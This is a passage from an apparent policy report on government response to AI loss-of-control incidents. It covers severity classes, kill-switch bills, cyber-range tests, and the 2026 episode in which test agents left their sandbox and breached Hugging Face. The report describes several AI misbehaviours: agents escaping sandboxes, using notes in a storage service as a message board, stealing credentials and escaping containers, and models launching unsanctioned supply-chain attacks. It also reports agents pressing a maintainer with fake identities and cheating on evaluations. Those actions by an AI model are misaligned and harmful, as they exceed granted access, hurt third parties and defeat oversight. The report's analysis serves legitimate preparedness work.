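Deciding how severe an incident is may be the least developed task. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Wasil and colleagues recommend agreeing on "red lines" or triggers beforehand, but leave the choice of triggers to the planners. The CAISI+ proposal would let the director issue "Critical AI Threat Warnings" through the channels used for terrorism warnings, and put assessments in the President's daily intelligence briefing. It reserves those assessments for "imminent or critical risks", but leaves the director to decide which risks are critical.

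To coordinate agencies, CNAS would make CAISI the government's lead on AI risks and add a working group on AI and national security, run jointly by the White House science office and the National Security Council. The CAISI+ director could call emergency meetings of the council's senior committees. Either arrangement might have brought the bank supervisor and the health ministry together by 10:00 in the invented emergency, but neither would have provided any power over the supplier.

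Somani and colleagues consider firewalls and malware detection essential for containment but possibly insufficient. They warn that containment may fail if an AI system has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices, so they want developers to prepare fast, flexible measures. CNAS wants AI companies to help update CISA's response playbooks.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal policy, suggests that agencies study the feasibility and cost of "model-containment playbooks" and identify any missing legal powers. It also calls for investment in rapid response, biological defence and infrastructure protection, and for legal certainty so that developers can share lessons from incidents. These are reasonable assignments for agencies, but a responder could not follow them during an emergency.

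The designs are weakest on support for recovery. None of Wasil and colleagues' ten recommendations, and none of CNAS's six on incident response, would give a small hospital engineers or cash to rebuild its systems. The researchers come mostly from AI policy, which usually focuses on what a model might do, and this may be why they pay less attention to its victims. A country that followed these designs closely would have a good warning and assessment service, but it would still have to find engineers if twenty hospitals needed them.

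Incidents should be investigated afterwards. CNAS recommends a permanent mechanism for reviews, and the CAISI+ memo suggests considering powers to demand evidence, like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents. Without such powers, investigators would learn mainly what the developer chose to tell them. Arguably, an office separate from the emergency responders should do this job, because a developer may tell responders less during an emergency if it expects them to investigate it later.

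### Where to house it

The proposals disagree more about where in government the body should sit than about its tasks. CNAS, OpenAI and the CAISI+ memo all build on CAISI, which is part of the national standards institute in the Commerce Department. The memo would give CAISI's director a direct line to the President, whereas OpenAI would have the director report to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet official. A draft House bill from June 2026 would give CAISI a permanent legal basis. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, CAISI's work under the bill would consist of voluntary standards, evaluations and monitoring of AI progress, which are quite different from emergency response.

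CAISI's advantage is its technical knowledge. The CAISI+ memo argues that CAISI's evaluations have earned it credibility with industry, and developers may also speak more freely to an office that can't punish them. But testing models on an agreed schedule does little to prepare staff for urgent decisions, such as which hospitals to reconnect.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill discussed below, would instead give emergency powers to the Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA. CISA already works with power companies and hospitals, though it has less expertise in how AI models work internally. A White House group could settle disputes between departments, but it would have few staff for operations, and a new president could dissolve it.

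The intelligence agencies are another option, and their director already chairs the Super Intelligence Force. According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), the Force is to review how agencies learn of AI breaches and failures and how the government could respond better, including under powers it already has. Intelligence agencies may be the quickest to find out whether a foreign state is behind an incident. But a hospital or a foreign government might hesitate to give them its logs, and secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the response afterwards.

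CISA is probably the best place for the duty desk, because victims often won't know that an AI agent is involved. In the invented emergency, the supplier called the national cyber agency because it thought it had been hacked. CAISI could send specialists to the same room, and a small White House group could settle disputes. Dividing the work this way would create handovers, so the law would have to name one person in charge from the first call.

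### Circuit-breakers, escalation and three severity classes

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for the containment stage. It covers only catastrophic loss of control, and first separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible. In the impossible cases, a response plan is useless, and only preparation beforehand can help. For instance, engineers could fit energy systems with physical shutdown controls that software can't override. Enough preparation might turn some impossible cases into extremely costly ones.

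Gruetzemacher divides the extremely costly cases into accidental and adversarial loss of control. In an accidental case, people lose control even though no AI system is trying to escape. Several systems might react to one another faster than people can intervene, or a society might depend on AI for so long that it can no longer manage without it. In an adversarial case, an AI system intentionally undermines human control.

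Accidental cases call for circuit-breakers, automatic cut-offs that operators install in advance and can reset quickly. Stock exchanges, for example, halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings leave the safe range. A breaker stops a runaway interaction by separating the systems involved.

An adversary can adapt, so a quick reset may only give it another attempt. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends graduated escalation for adversarial cases. Responders first isolate particular systems, then disrupt networks, and shut down infrastructure only as the final step. Each step needs approval from a more senior official than the last and stays in force until responders have verified that the threat is gone.

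The scheme also has three severity classes, which apply to both kinds of case:

| Class | Restrictions needed | Circuit-breakers (accidental) | Escalation (adversarial) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Local measures, at most at a single facility | Automatic shut-off, sealed test environments, points where a person must approve the next step | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI |
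| 1 | Serious restrictions on data centres, networks or robots | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks into separate parts, emergency control of computing | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, an international response |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Simultaneous shutdowns and disconnection across borders | Shutdown of power and production |

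A Class 2 shutdown would almost certainly cause a catastrophe, since it could interrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, so it is reserved for threats that are even worse. Gruetzemacher considers automatic breakers generally unsuitable at this level because a false alarm would do too much harm. The decision would need very strong evidence and the highest political authority, though he concedes that such evidence may be hard to get quickly.

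The classes help planners match a response to a threat, but they are less useful to an official who has to classify an incident. Class 1 covers incidents severe enough to merit serious restrictions on infrastructure, but the official is still deciding whether those restrictions are merited. A trigger based on harm would have to include a measure of severity.

Containment limits an AI system but may not destroy it, so it must stay in place until responders have removed the threat. A copy may still be running in a confined part of the network or be stored on a machine that responders have switched off. If they reconnect the network before removing every copy, the system can start again with the same abilities, and perhaps with knowledge of how the first response worked. Gruetzemacher calls removing the threat before reconnection "threat neutralisation". In an accidental case, this may only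 require disabling the mechanism through which several systems coordinated. In an adversarial case, responders might have to search a very large number of devices or replace the equipment.

As an example of how this could work, suppose the agent in the invented emergency had copied itself to two commercial data centres before its developer stopped the original at 08:30.

A breaker could have helped much earlier, at 03:00, if the supplier had set its update system to return to the previous version whenever ten customers lost access within a few minutes. This would have worked whether the cause was a bug, a criminal or an AI agent. When the agent changed the setting again, the breaker would have tripped again, a good sign that something was adapting to the response and that it was time to escalate.

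Responders would have to treat this agent as an adversary because it undoes repairs and survives the loss of its original machine. Whether it counts as adversarial is debatable, since its only goal is to make its test run faster. But responders can find out whether a system adapts to their response sooner than they can find out what it intends, and knowing whether it adapts is more useful to them.

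The developer's shutdown and the isolation of the supplier's server are Class 0 measures. Once responders discover the copies, they move to Class 1 and ask both data centres to close the affected sections. By noon, one data centre's operator wants to reopen because another customer, a pharmacy network, is offline. If it reopens before responders have found the copies and cancelled every key, an agent could return to the supplier's build system and undo the morning's work. It would be better to keep the section closed and move the pharmacy network to spare machines elsewhere. Responders do not move to Class 2, because cutting the region's power would hurt the hospitals far more than the agent has.

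Gruetzemacher similarly argues that leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they know the country has enough backup food, medicine and power to live through it. Spare computing capacity in a reserve would serve the same purpose on a smaller scale by allowing responders to wait.

One of his design rules is that a compromised circuit-breaker should default to disconnection. This is sensible for a group of trading agents, but disconnecting a hospital's sign-in service would lock out the nurses. A safer default there might be a local copy of the last working version.

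### The dispute over shutdown powers

Gruetzemacher thinks breakers could be introduced now with fairly little political difficulty, but that escalation would require a national security framework to authorise it. Two competing bills, both introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026, would create such a power.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917 in the U.S. House of Representatives, would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, and to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to keep the ability to stop a model, cut off its users or shut it down completely, and the homeland security secretary could order them to use it. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order on its own servers, so the government would not get its own switch.

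The rival FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, December 2026), an opinion article in The Hill, proposed a narrower power over data centres.

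| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Wasinger and Yang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Homeland security secretary, acting through CISA | Commerce secretary | An independent authority, not named |
| What the decision requires | A "covered incident" has occurred | A present or impending risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage | An independently verified, imminent existential threat and no safer alternative |
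| Who must act | The model's developer or operator | The model's developer | Data centre operators |
| How long it lasts | No expiry date | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one, renewable on a fresh finding | Automatic expiry, length not given |
| Review | The company can petition the secretary, then a federal appeals court | A hearing where the secretary must justify the order, then the courts; reports to Congress | Mandatory review by courts and Congress |

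The main weakness of the AI Kill Switch Act is that its trigger is too broad. Covered incidents include unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage, which is a clear threshold. They also include any case in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. Read literally, this covers ordinary reward hacking, so a secretary who wanted to act against a company would almost always have grounds.

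The trigger is also too narrow because it excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing". That July, OpenAI disclosed that its experimental models had left a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It is unclear whether the bill would cover such a case, since officials could argue that the structured test ended when the models got out, and OpenAI's lawyers could argue that it didn't. The invented emergency raises the same problem because it also begins in a developer's test.

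The safeguards are weaker than those in the FRONTIER Act. An order must be proportionate, but it remains in force while the company appeals. If the secretary doesn't answer a petition within five days, the petition counts as refused. The secretary must consider the danger to critical infrastructure when writing the rules on shutdown capability, but the bill doesn't repeat this requirement for the orders themselves. The requirement would be worth adding there, since some hospitals may depend on the model.

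The FRONTIER Act's time limits and burden of proof protect better against a government that wants to punish a company. But the invented emergency might not reach the Act's high threshold. The two bills would also conflict, because the FRONTIER Act would make its procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, rejects a mandatory kill switch. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he argues that the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately, and far more likely to use it wrongly. His point about speed seems largely right for the early hours of an incident. In the invented emergency, nobody knew which developer to contact until 07:00, and the developer's managers stopped the test within minutes of hearing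 about the problem, without an order. An order would matter more if a company refused or delayed.

Reason also describes the bill as a knee-jerk reaction to the Hugging Face incident. The dates don't quite support this, because the bill has a drafting stamp of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident.

Wasinger and Yang accept that a government could misuse emergency powers, but argue for limiting those powers by law rather than doing without them. Their safeguards include very high standards of evidence, narrow targeting, protection for essential services and triggers that Congress defines in advance. Because a threat may unfold within hours, an independent authority would approve a shutdown quickly, and courts and Congress would review it afterwards.

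This is a good list, but it doesn't say who the independent authority would be. It could be a judge on call or a small panel with technical advisers, and it would need practice with the evidence before an emergency. Narrow targeting is also difficult in a data centre, where a dangerous operation may share a building with a bank's records. Wasinger and Yang want chips that can verify their own location and be disabled on officials' orders. These might allow a more precise shutdown, but they would also create a new target for hackers.

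They would also give the US a way to cut dangerous AI operations abroad off from its networks, with a legal ban on using it for censorship. This would do little about copies already running in the US. They also propose a crisis channel with Beijing.

Perhaps the best argument for a statute is that the government already exerts this kind of pressure without one, as when it had Anthropic suspend access to a model. A law with a clear trigger, an expiry date and a right of appeal could limit officials as well as empower them. The FRONTIER Act is closer to such a law than the AI Kill Switch Act is.

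In November 2026, California published recommendations for an emergency shutdown power, and three members of Congress released an outline of a SAFE AI Act that includes a similar power. According to *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a Bureau of AI blog post for risk managers, the published summaries of both proposals do not specify what evidence would justify an order.

It is uncertain whether Congress will act. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September the FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a committee hearing. Any bill not passed by early January 2027 will lapse. Democrats won both chambers in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is unclear what form their AI legislation will take.

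### Whether the country needs a separate body

A sceptic could accept all the tasks above and still see no need for a new organisation, because cyber agencies already handle break-ins and disaster agencies already help hospitals that lose power. Much of the work in the invented emergency was of this kind, such as replacing keys, restoring machines and diverting ambulances. A new agency would have to recruit its own responders and earn the trust of every hospital and bank, and in its first years it might be worse at this work than the existing agencies.

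The existing agencies lack knowledge of the AI system and a plan for when ordinary containment fails. Somani and colleagues' doubts about firewalls and malware detection are relevant here, though they are expert judgements, not measurements. An AI specialist on the 05:00 call might have suggested that the intruder was an agent with several keys, and that the quickest remedy was to find its developer. This supports creating a permanent AI team with access to the emergency agencies' staff and equipment more strongly than it supports creating a large independent agency.

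Another objection is that the people who understand these systems work for the companies. CNAS agrees that a handful of companies hold most of the technical expertise and that the government is trying to catch up. But it adds that the companies lack national security expertise and have no commercial incentive to manage risks to the whole country. OpenAI concedes part of this, writing in its blueprint that no private company can replicate the government's classified intelligence or its knowledge of biological and nuclear defence. A developer whose agent has just broken into a hospital supplier also has an interest in making the incident look less serious.

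The body therefore needs enough experts to question a developer's account, but it needn't match the developer's research staff. A weak body may provide little more than the appearance of a check. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release but could not block them, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the evaluation requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. It suggests that, with about five leading developers, government evaluations could be faster and more independent than those from a new market of private assessors.

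Some critics would leave safety to the companies altogether. Thierer warns that official rules can create a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the minimum and stop competing to do better. This is a serious argument against detailed rules for building models, but a weaker one against an emergency body, which would help victims after a failure and needn't set a standard for developers.

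Relying on companies' promises to regulate themselves is also questionable. OpenAI itself writes that the world needs more than voluntary commitments and individual company policies. It proposes a single federal framework that would override state laws on the same risks, though it has an interest in that proposal. CNAS expects voluntary information sharing to become less reliable as companies have more to lose from openness. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, would eventually allow government-approved private firms to take over routine checks, but insists that the government keep the authority to act when they fail.

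Even a very careful developer has authority only over its own systems, so it could not have made the decision about the supplier's rebuild.

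## Tests of AI systems on simulated networks

How soon a country needs somebody to make such a decision depends partly on how fast an AI agent can get through a network and whether it would attack one without instructions. Most of the public evidence on both questions comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tracked the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023. It mainly uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent works alone towards a set goal over many steps.

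### Two small networks without defenders

An early range, called The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The agent starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) divides the attack into 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete all 32 steps.

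AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test, doing so in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. A run that stops at step 22 counts as a failure, but a real company would still have to clean up after an attack that got that far.

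A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. These samples are too small to rank the models, since three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. It is clearer that no model had finished the range before April and that two had by May.

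AISI has also published results for an industrial range called Cooling Tower, which is more relevant to power and water systems. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer that operates physical equipment. Mythos Preview failed in April because it got stuck in the office-computing part of the range. The newer version succeeded in 3 of 10 runs.

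The claim that AI agents can't handle industrial systems at all is out of date, but the evidence comes from one model on one simulated plant. Real plants run very different equipment, and many have operators who can take over by hand and safety devices that don't depend on the network. Completing the seven steps therefore doesn't show that an agent could keep a city's water off for a day.

Neither range had active defenders, and agents were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded from the April results only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, and said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

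AISI measures the trend with shorter tasks that each test a particular hacking skill. It estimates how long a task can be, in a human expert's working time, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. In February 2026 AISI found that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend. At that rate the length grows almost sixfold in a year, so a reserve that reviewed its assumptions annually would often be planning for agents much weaker than current ones. The estimate is imprecise because only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the two newest models solved nearly all of them.

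### A better-protected network

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its machines have automatic protection, and its access controls are much stronger than those in The Last Ones. The designers did not deliberately leave a way in. To succeed, an agent had to gain administrator control of the research systems.

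The prediction was shown to be wrong on 1 December, when AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. An infrastructure fault cut short one further run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although it had earlier posted the best result on The Last Ones in The Decoder's comparison. Success on an undefended network is evidently a poor guide to success on a protected one, and the success rate in completed runs rose from zero to 100% within a single generation of models.

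Some conditions favoured the agents. A setup error gave them more access at the start than AISI intended, though no login credentials. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other limits of the test. AISI had turned off one of Windows' security features for technical reasons, the software lacked the latest updates, and no security team was watching. The network also had no real users and no cloud services, which most companies now rely on.

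Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The result is therefore probably more relevant to a small hospital with nobody monitoring its network at night than to a large bank.

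*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports more mixed results from tests on real software and hardware. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol and discovered previously unknown flaws in widely used software, but it left most of the medium and hard challenges and all of those in the top category unsolved. Its perfect score on Zero Energy is therefore a poor guide to how it would do against an arbitrary real target.

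AISI ran these ranges to find out what the models can do, and for Zero Energy it disabled the safeguards that would normally block such activity. This is a good reason not to expect the same behaviour from a public chatbot. The reason is weaker for an agent in a developer's own test, where staff may have switched off the same safeguards, and for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. AISI found that the best open-weight models trailed the leading models in hacking ability by four to seven months. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027.

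### Attacks that nobody requested

The agents on the ranges were instructed to attack, unlike an agent in an AI control incident. AISI discovered uninstructed attacks by accident in July 2026. It ran seven models 122 times on two ranges, with live internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

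Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts an earlier one had left behind, so the runs were not independent. AISI had also misconfigured some prompts, which led the agent to believe wrongly that it could not solve the task within its limits. No instruction specifically barred it from deceiving people or misusing the internet connection. For these reasons, nine in 43 should not be read as the chance that Mythos 5 will misbehave. But in some runs an agent misbehaved even though it had everything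 needed for the intended solution.

In September AISI studied similar behaviour in full simulation, again with the filters off. GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others will install) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The article doesn't give the number of runs, so it is hard to judge how precise these rates are.

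Astra often asked for permission before attacking. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which Astra sometimes treated as approval. When AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the task to listed local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. Clearer instructions may reduce the risk, but an emergency plan can't assume that every developer has written them or that every agent will follow them.

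The September results are hard to interpret mainly because Astra may have detected that the network was simulated. A model that detects a simulation might attack more freely because nobody can get hurt, or behave better because it is probably being tested. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that in realistic browsing and office settings Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful unauthorised actions. This finding and the September results could both be correct, since a model may be safer at office work and more dangerous when solving a hard security problem.

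Less dramatic rule-breaking is common. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested in its cyber evaluations tried to cheat at least sometimes. AISI counts an action as cheating if it serves the task's goal but is prohibited or outside the task's scope. Undetected cheating can inflate a model's score. For emergency planners, it is also a sign that agents may look for routes their operators never considered, as the agent in the invented emergency did.

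The supply-chain results are the most relevant to a national-scale AI incident because a malicious change to shared software can reach everyone who installs it, whereas a break-in to one office network harms one organisation. None of these tests measured what would happen next, such as how many organisations would install the change before somebody noticed or whether their services would fail. The evidence supports planning for an AI agent that starts such an incident, but it doesn't show how likely that is.

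### Attack speed and decision speed

AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a person 20 hours, but an agent could be faster or slower. The table compares actual times from the Zero Energy runs with responders' delays and deadlines.

| What happens | Time |
|---|---|
| AISI stops every run after the alert in its July test | Within 1 hour |
| GPT-6.2 Astra solves Zero Energy, fastest run | 5 hours 18 minutes |
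| GPT-6.2 Astra solves Zero Energy, median run | 15.4 hours |
| A person completes The Last Ones (AISI's estimate) | 20 hours |
| California's shortest reporting deadline runs out | 24 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra solves Zero Energy, median run | 42.6 hours |
| The EU code's deadline for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure runs out | 2 days |
| AISI notices the unsanctioned activity in its July test | About 3 days |
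| New York's reporting deadline runs out | 3 days |

Governments don't seem to publish how long they need to convene the right people for an AI emergency. A cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions gives a rough idea of how quickly politicians respond. The department announced disruption on Friday 27 November 2026, and by Monday the Prime Minister was telling a parliamentary committee about an urgent investigation, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*. Technical staff had presumably started work much earlier.

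If an agent got into a network like Zero Energy at 18:00 on a Friday and worked at GPT-6.2 Astra's median pace, it would have administrator control by about 09:30 on Saturday. The slower GPT-6 Astra would have it by early Sunday afternoon. A committee that met on Monday morning would be too late to prevent the takeover, though it could discuss the recovery.

A real attack might take longer, because the agent would first have to break into the network and might slow down to avoid detection. Controlling a network is also different from causing an outage. But an agent can do damage before it controls the whole network, so planners can't count on having 15 hours.

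The July test suggests that noticing an attack may take longer than stopping it. The activity began on 25 July, but AISI's security team received no alert until the morning of 28 July. Staff then stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour. But AISI had advantages that a national standing body would lack, because it owned the machines, controlled the agents and could stop the test without asking anyone.

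Decisions about containment therefore have to be made before the emergency. A duty officer should be able to order steps that are quick to reverse, such as isolating a server, cancelling keys or pausing a supplier's updates, without waiting for a meeting. This requires a law defining whom such orders bind. For steps that would cut off patients or payments, the plan should name a senior official and a deputy, both reachable at night, and set out what happens if neither answers. Hospitals and banks would need to list the connections they can't lose.

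The tests don't show how often an alarm would be false, so the duty officer should be able to take only reversible steps without approval. Most decisions about recovery can wait for a committee. Planners could draft the order in which to reconnect hospitals and banks, and ministers could revise it during the days or weeks that a rebuild takes.

Planners also need to decide who gets help first if there are many victims at once. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so $10,000 would pay for about 60 runs. Someone with an equally capable model that lacked safeguards could start them all on the same evening. A reserve with only enough engineers for one supplier and its customers would have too few people to respond to attacks on that scale.

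## The AI incidents of 2026 and who responded

No AI incident of 2026 came close to that scale, but AI agents broke into a real company and sent false information to real public offices. These cases are the first direct evidence of who notices an AI control incident, who stops it and how long the victims wait to hear about it, though most of the details come from the companies involved.

### A warning without an incident

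Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 came out in spring 2026 with much stronger hacking skills than earlier models, and the US government improvised its first response of the year before anything had gone wrong. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, the White House hastily set up an interagency task force in the days after their release, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chief executives to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, CISA still had no access to Mythos.

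IFP uses this account to argue for a larger CAISI budget, so it has a reason to stress the disorder. The bank meeting looks like a modest success, since officials reached the right people within days. Banks have supervisors who can summon them, which helped, and a similar meeting of hospital software suppliers would have been much harder to arrange. CISA's lack of access was more serious, because the agency could hardly advise hospitals and utilities about a model it had never tried.

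This was also an easy test because no attack was under way, so a delay of a few days did little harm. An attack at the pace GPT-6.2 Astra reached in AISI's tests would have left no time for such a delay. Officials would probably start from a better position now, because the June order created a clearinghouse and a way to see models early.

### Missed signs before the Hugging Face breach

In the best-documented incident of the year, OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, using a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in worked. The agents ran in sandboxes, sealed-off virtual computers without internet access, and could fetch software only from Artifactory, a storage service that OpenAI hosted internally.

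Some of the tasks may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198.

The trouble had started two months earlier, during training, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, which turned the service into a message board. By 26 May agents had tricked Artifactory into fetching things from the internet for them. An internal team saw some of this around then, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't realise how significant it was.

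On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about scanning inside the research network. The staff on call traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and said there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed Artifactory, and responders found evidence of an administrator-level takeover. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service and resumed the cyber tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents got onto the internet again through a different flaw.

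The responders had closed one route without fixing the cause, as the supplier's engineers do at 03:00 in the invented emergency. An outside body might well have made the same mistake, because these people had full access to the machines and still judged the activity harmless. A clear rule about when to stop a test would have helped more than an outside body. OpenAI has since adopted such a rule for its most severe alerts. Responders should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A national duty officer could apply the same time limit to reversible steps.

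OpenAI also had monitors that might have prevented the breach. They read a model's written reasoning, and OpenAI already used them in much of its other work, but it did not run them on these tests. It now says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI made that judgement in hindsight, after studying the incident to improve the monitors.

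### The attack of 11–13 July

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to reconstruct the attack from the agents' records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a new message board, where they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. They shared tools and assigned work to one another, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

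On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early on Saturday 11 July, an agent uploaded a specially built data file that made one of Hugging Face's servers return its secret settings. Less than twelve hours later, agents could run commands on a server. On Sunday they collected passwords and keys from servers in four regions, and shortly after midnight they began copying source code. Altogether they ran code on 41 of the company's servers.

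On the way, an agent had taken over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base. Modal's own platform was not affected. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) made this second victim public on 28 July, 19 days after the takeover and a week after OpenAI's first announcement. For responders, the incident shows that the first known victim may not be the only one and that an attacker can operate from a bystander's compromised system.

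Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), concludes that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without stealing anything. They believed that the automated scorer would reject a flag they hadn't earned, so they looked for information about how it worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the attack did not improve their scores.

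Hugging Face had recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions when it drew its conclusion. That conclusion was reasonable but seems to have been partly wrong. Responders who have only the victim's logs should probably expect to misjudge an agent's goal, so they should base their countermeasures on what the agent has done.

### How the victim coped

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself, with a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a fairly conventional response. The company's staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and brought in outside forensic specialists. They also changed the alarm system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This change suggests that the weekend had slowed the response, though the company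 doesn't say so.

The staff used AI models to read a log of more than 17,000 events and work out what the agents had touched, which took hours instead of the days it would usually have taken. They first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on their own computers, which also kept stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

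SANS asks about this problem in its readiness questionnaire, and Hugging Face faced it during an emergency. Hugging Face was unusually well placed to solve it because sharing open models is its business, but a regional hospital would not have been able to. A reserve could keep a capable model tested and ready, along with the machines to run it and a few people who have used it on real logs.

In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face's security team with detecting and stopping the activity. That is probably right, but the attack may also have been weakening on its own. METR found that a large share of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July and could not establish why, so it is hard to tell how well Hugging Face's defences would have held against all 700 agents for another week.

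### Four days without a suspect

When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it did not know which model had attacked it or who was running that model. OpenAI got in touch the next day, 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI's agents were still active and had by then begun attacking the company's own research network.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool at OpenAI raised an alarm about unusual activity in Artifactory accounts. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, such as keys and tokens, in OpenAI's cloud systems. They also broke out of their container and took full control of the machine it ran on. OpenAI, like AISI in its July test, was dealing with its own agents on its own machines.

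On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. Hugging Face also said its investigation had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service. OpenAI announced its part in the breach the next day.

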